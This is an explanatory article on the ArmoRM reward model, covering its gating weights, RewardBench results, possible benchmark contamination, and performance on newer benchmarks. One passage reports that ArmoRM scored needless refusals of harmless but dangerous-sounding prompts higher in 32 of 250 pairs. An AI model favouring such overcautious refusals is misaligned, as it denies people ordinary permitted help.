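Wang, Xiong and colleagues give a real example in ArmoRM's model card on Hugging Face. The prompt asks for synonyms for "beautiful", and the answer is a bare list of nine words, with "Stunning" in it twice. The example comes from HelpSteer's validation set, so human ratings are available for comparison (on a scale of 0 to 4):

| Objective | Human rating | ArmoRM's prediction |
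|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 |

The predictions are all too low but in roughly the right order. Verbosity has the largest error, 0.7 points, and it is the score the correction depends on. One answer isn't enough to judge the heads.

The three final weights with the largest magnitude are code complexity at 0.199, HelpSteer's verbosity at −0.109 and UltraFeedback's instruction-following at 0.079. The negative weight on verbosity comes from the correction, but the large weight on code complexity is strange because the question has nothing to do with code.

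One possible reason is that the code-complexity head, though trained only on answers about code, may pick up something in ordinary text that helps predict which list of synonyms people prefer. Another is that the heads overlap so much that many sets of weights give almost the same ranking, and nothing in the training favours the set a person would find sensible. In both cases, the label "code complexity" does little to explain why the answer got its score.

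The sample code prints only the top three weights, and the two positive ones add up to 0.28. The gating network's weights sum to 1 before the verbosity correction, so most of the total probably belongs to objectives that the code doesn't print.

Even sensible weights wouldn't explain why one answer beats another, because the weights depend only on the prompt. The model card gives scores for two more answers to the same question, a numbered list of 15 synonyms and a refusal to answer. All three answers, including the first, get identical weights, so the difference between them must come from their scores on the objectives.

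Yifan Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, make this objection to reward models with gating networks in general. A weight shows which prompts a component is used for, but not how it judges the answers. They propose multiplying the weight by the difference between the component's scores for the two answers:

contribution of component k = weight_k × [r_k(A) − r_k(B)]

In the three-objective example above, helpfulness contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 in favour of A. Correctness contributes nothing, despite its weight of 0.3, because the answers tie on it. Verbosity contributes −0.42 × 0.5 = −0.21, so B scores higher. Someone who looked only at the weights would name helpfulness as the main reason. ArmoRM outputs both the scores and the weights, so a developer can do this calculation for any pair of answers.

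To test the idea, Wang, Mu and colleagues trained a model with 20 unnamed components on preferences from Reddit. For each component, they picked the examples that ranked highest by weight, by score difference or by the product of the two. The component and the whole model preferred the same answer in 77.9% of the examples picked by weight, 85.6% of those picked by score difference and 93.4% of those picked by the product.

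That favours the product, but training had encouraged distinct patterns in this same quantity, which gave it an advantage. A more direct test showed little difference between the three methods. Removing the component changed the model's choice in about 8% of the examples under each. High agreement can also mean that the components are nearly identical. Without the training terms that kept them apart, agreement reached 99.8%, and removing a component changed almost nothing. ArmoRM's heads have names and separate ratings, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but its overlapping objectives could also produce high agreement that means little.

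Gating weights can be more informative if training encourages it. In their earlier paper, Wang, Mu and colleagues found that a conventional gating network with five components spread its weights almost evenly, at 99.6% of the maximum evenness. Adding training terms that favored sparse weights and distinct components cut this to 15.7%. For a question about whether to crush garlic ten minutes before cooking, the network then put 88% of the weight on a component that mostly handled cooking. Changing the weights by hand also shifted the model's preferences in predictable ways. ArmoRM's gating network was trained without these terms.

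## ArmoRM on RewardBench and in later work

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM only on RewardBench, which they describe as the sole benchmark then available for language-model reward models. ArmoRM scored 89.0, the highest on the public leaderboard at the end of May 2024.

### What RewardBench measures

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gives two answers to each prompt. One is better, usually for a reason a person can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher by any margin.

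| Category | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | a strong chatbot's reply | a weaker chatbot's reply |
| Chat Hard | 456 | a reply that follows the instruction | often a fluent reply to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | a refusal of a harmful request, or an answer to a harmless one | the reverse |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | working code or a correct maths solution | code with a bug or a wrong solution |
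| Prior sets | about 17,000 | the preferred answer in one of four older datasets | the other answer |

The four main categories count equally in the overall score. Prior sets count half, because Lambert and colleagues consider them noisy and their tasks poorly defined. ArmoRM's overall score is therefore

(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 400.35 / 4.5 = 89.0

When Chat and Reasoning have equal weight, a Chat pair affects the total score about four times as much as an average Reasoning pair. Within Reasoning, the 447 maths pairs together count as much as the 984 code pairs.

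Lambert and colleagues also tried to stop models from winning by favouring length, so they designed the benchmark with better answers that are about as long as the worse ones or shorter. That makes RewardBench an easy test of ArmoRM's verbosity correction. Even if the correction also penalises useful detail, it would make ArmoRM choose the worse answer in few pairs.

### A few weeks in first place

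Wang and colleagues list most of the scores below, and the figures for Cohere's model come from ArmoRM's model card.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |
| ArmoRM | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Cohere's May 2024 model | 88.3 | 96.4 | 71.3 | 92.7 | 97.7 | 78.2 |
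| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 |
| Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |

Wang dates ArmoRM's first place on RewardBench to May 2024. The 8 June version of the RewardBench paper still ranks ArmoRM first, ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 88.1. But the ArmoRM paper, also from June, already lists Nemotron higher, so the lead lasted a few weeks at most. By October the leading models scored about 94. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists NVIDIA's 70B model at 93.9 and a 27B model from the Chinese company Skywork at 94.3.

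Wang and colleagues describe ArmoRM as nearly on par with Nemotron, which has over 40 times as many parameters. Their overall scores are close, partly because of the prior sets, four older datasets that count toward the overall score. On the four main categories alone, Nemotron averages 92.0 and ArmoRM 90.8. ArmoRM's gating network had also trained on 93,000 pairs from one of the prior sets and 157,000 from the family of datasets that supplies another. Training on one part of a dataset and testing on another is normal practice, but it means that some of the test data resembled ArmoRM's training data.

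ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher on RewardBench than the earlier model that supplied its backbone. Chat Hard added 2.6 points, Reasoning 2.4 and Safety 1.0, while small losses on Chat and the prior sets subtracted about 0.6. Most of the Safety gain came from 136 questions that a responsible chatbot shouldn't answer, where accuracy rose from 61.8% to 79.4%. ArmoRM also scored the refusal higher in all of another 154 pairs with unsafe prompts. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, it scored the needless refusal higher in 32 of 250 pairs, compared with 27 for the earlier model.

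The leaderboard also includes the reward model that Wang and co-authors had trained for DPA. It scored 49.8% on Chat Hard, no better than guessing, and 59.7% on Reasoning. That model was built on Mistral 7B and had fewer objectives than ArmoRM, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, training on named objectives wasn't enough to produce a high score.

Later papers often give ArmoRM's RewardBench score as 90.4, and the difference probably comes from how the score is calculated. Without the prior sets, the average of the four remaining categories is 90.8. That average uses the published Safety score of 92.2, but weighting the five Safety subsets by their number of pairs, as Lambert and colleagues say they do, gives 90.5. With that correction, the four-category average is 90.4.

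### The maths pairs

Nearly all of ArmoRM's gain in Reasoning comes from maths. Its accuracy on the maths pairs was 98.7%, against 77.9% for the model that supplied its backbone. On code, their accuracy differed by about one percentage point.

RewardBench's maths pairs and part of ArmoRM's training data both come from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Lambert and colleagues took the benchmark's pairs from the test set of the dataset's second phase. Wang and colleagues list 80,000 pairs from "PRM-Phase-2" among the data for the gating network, but don't state whether they left out the test set. If they didn't, the network trained repeatedly on some of the questions it was later tested on, since 10,000 training steps of 1,024 pairs come to about ten passes through the data. If they did, the benchmark questions were new to the network but came from a dataset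 it had trained on.

That familiarity could matter because the maths pairs seem to contain a cue unrelated to mathematics. The correct answers are reference solutions, whereas a version of GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. Lambert and colleagues warn that formats in the Reasoning category may include such spurious correlations, and their results support the warning. A reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters got 95.1% of the maths pairs right but between 49% and 68% of the code pairs, depending on the programming language. GPT-4 Turbo got 76.3% on maths and about 98% on code. The small model is unlikely to have been better at checking mathematics. Another small model got just 4.3% of the maths pairs right. Guessing would get about half, so that model must have been responding to something that reliably separates the two kinds of answer, and scoring the wrong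 kind higher.

ArmoRM's gating network takes only the prompt as input, so it can't detect an answer's style directly. But it can give more weight on maths problems to the heads that happen to score reference solutions higher. Training on pairs from PRM800K could produce this weighting, depending on how Wang and colleagues built the pairs, which they don't explain.

The maths pairs matter for ArmoRM's rank. If it had scored 77.9% on them, as the older model did, its overall score would have been 86.7, still ahead of GPT-4 Turbo but behind Cohere's model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cohere's model may have had the same advantage, since it scored 97.7 on Reasoning and Cohere hasn't disclosed how it trained the model.

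The RewardBench paper mentions contamination only briefly, as a risk if developers train directly on two of the chat tests that supply its prompts. Nathan Lambert later reported in a GitHub post, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, that several top models had trained on a Skywork dataset that overlapped with the benchmark. Lambert looked for shared runs of at least seven words and found matches for more than half of the maths prompts (233) and about 300 of the code prompts.

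The overlap seems to have been accidental. Some of Skywork's prompts came from Magpie, a method that gets a language model to invent user requests by giving it an empty chat template. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained the model used here, Llama 3.1 405B, on some of the benchmark's prompts, and that the model then reproduced them. The leaderboard now flags models known to have used the Skywork dataset. This case doesn't involve ArmoRM, which came out months before that dataset. Running the same search on ArmoRM's 80,000 maths pairs would be a good first step in finding out whether its own data has a similar overlap.

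### Harder tests

Liu and colleagues ran ArmoRM on six newer benchmarks as part of a comparison of open reward models. The table compares it with GPT-4o, an 8B Skywork model from 2024, and the smallest model in Skywork's 2025 series (0.6B).

| Benchmark | What it tests | ArmoRM | GPT-4o | Skywork 8B (2024) | Skywork 0.6B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | described above | 90.4 | 86.7 | 93.1 | 85.2 |
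| RewardBench 2 | picking the best of four answers | 66.5 | 64.9 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| PPE Preference | predicting people's choices between chatbots | 60.6 | 67.7 | 62.2 | 65.3 |
| PPE Correctness | telling right answers from wrong ones | 60.6 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 68.3 |
| RMB | matching an AI judge's preferences | 64.6 | 73.8 | 66.6 | 74.5 |
| RM-Bench | spotting errors despite differences in style | 69.2 | 73.1 | 64.7 | 74.4 |
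| JudgeBench | judging hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.9 | 67.6 |
| Average without RewardBench | | 63.5 | 67.7 | 65.1 | 68.6 |

Wang and colleagues had suggested, based on RewardBench, that ArmoRM could be a cheaper replacement for GPT-4 in many annotation jobs. That is less convincing now that GPT-4o is clearly ahead on four of the six newer tests and tied with ArmoRM on JudgeBench. GPT-4o is a later model than the GPT-4 Turbo they mainly had in mind, but ArmoRM had beaten GPT-4o on RewardBench too. ArmoRM is still far cheaper to run, which may be enough for some jobs.

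ArmoRM isn't unusual in this. Liu and colleagues found that as models improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, their scores on other tests didn't consistently rise. They also found that 16 of RewardBench's top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor benchmark with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the model has to choose the one good answer out of four, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%. In a separate set, each prompt has many correct answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should score red and green about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and ArmoRM scored 24 points lower. The best model in the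 paper, an 8B model from Skywork's 2025 series, scored 84.1.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models without tuning them for either benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed more closely for these models than for other developers' models. Malik and colleagues see this as a sign that developers may have fitted their models to the first RewardBench.

RM-Bench is the benchmark most relevant to the verbosity correction. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt comes with a correct and an incorrect answer in each of three styles (concise, detailed and heavily formatted). Comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine pairs. The correct answer has the plainer style in the three "hard" pairs and the more elaborate style in the three "easy" pairs, and the styles match in the other three. A model that always picks the more elaborate answer, and guesses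 when the styles match, would get 100% on the easy pairs, 0% on the hard ones and 50% overall. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat guessing when the style favored the incorrect answer.

ArmoRM scored 69.2 on RM-Bench, 4.5 points higher than Skywork's 2024 model, which beat it on the original RewardBench. The verbosity correction may explain this lead, but OffsetBias, another 8B reward model based on Llama 3, scored 71.3 after its developers changed the training data to address bias. Liu and colleagues give only the overall scores, not the accuracy on the hard pairs, which is needed to tell whether ArmoRM resists an elaborate style or is simply good at spotting errors.

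### Data against design

Liu and colleagues trained the 2025 Skywork series with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and a single output, the design that Wang and colleagues had set out to improve on. Liu's team changed the data instead. People carefully checked a small set of preferences, language models labelled more by following those examples, and reward models then filtered a much larger pool, leaving 26 million pairs. The 0.6B model beat ArmoRM on five of the seven benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters.

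They also compared several 27B models built on Google's Gemma 2 and found that the variants with modified losses did worse on average than the original Skywork model. They caution that this covers only one family of models. The comparison also measures only accuracy, not whether a score comes with reasons. ArmoRM's RewardBench result had suggested that splitting the score into objectives could also lead to the best accuracy, but that now looks doubtful.

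The newest scores also warrant caution. Skywork's largest training run, on 40 million pairs, produced an 8B model that scored 97.8 on RewardBench and 96 on RM-Bench, but the company hasn't released the data. Zhilin Wang (2025) tested the model for overfitting in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Part of JudgeBench asks models to repeat their answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". This doesn't affect which answer is correct, so Zhilin Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters. The model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost only about 5 points each. This suggests that the model had partly learned the test's format, though Zhilin Wang calls the evidence indirect. He is also the first author of the work behind Nemotron's reward model, which competes with Skywork's.

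### Selecting answers and training on the score

Benchmarks like these are useful if they predict how well a reward model performs in practice. Malik and colleagues tested this for two uses of reward models, but ArmoRM wasn't among the models they named.

One use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, having each pick from 16 answers to each question on maths, coding, facts and other subjects. The average quality of a model's picks correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. ArmoRM's score of 66.5 therefore suggests that it would be useful for best-of-N sampling but well behind the best reward models.

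Reward models are also used to train language models with PPO, and the benchmark was much less informative about this use. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, against 17 reward models. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models built on Tulu and trained on similar prompts raised its average to around 60, even when their RewardBench 2 scores were as low as 49.8. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored between 69 and 73 on the benchmark and were the best of the 17 at picking answers, but they raised Tulu's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

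A reward model therefore seems to work best in PPO when it shares a lineage with the model it trains. ArmoRM's backbone is derived from Llama-3 8B Instruct, so a developer training a model from another family could benefit much less from it than its scores suggest. The experiment covers only one language model, and Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters. In a separate experiment, they found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model.

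### Downloads and the default output

Wang reports more than 400,000 downloads of ArmoRM from Hugging Face as of spring 2026. That is a lot for a research model, but an automated job can download the same model many times, so the figure isn't a count of users.

It is also unclear how many of those users looked at the 19 objectives. The model card's sample code gives access to all of them, but the card also includes a shorter "Easy to use Pipeline" that takes a conversation and returns one number between 0 and 1. By default, the pipeline cuts off anything beyond 4,096 tokens, so the score may not reflect the end of a long answer. One number is enough for ranking answers or labelling preference pairs, but it is the kind of unexplained score that ArmoRM was meant to replace.
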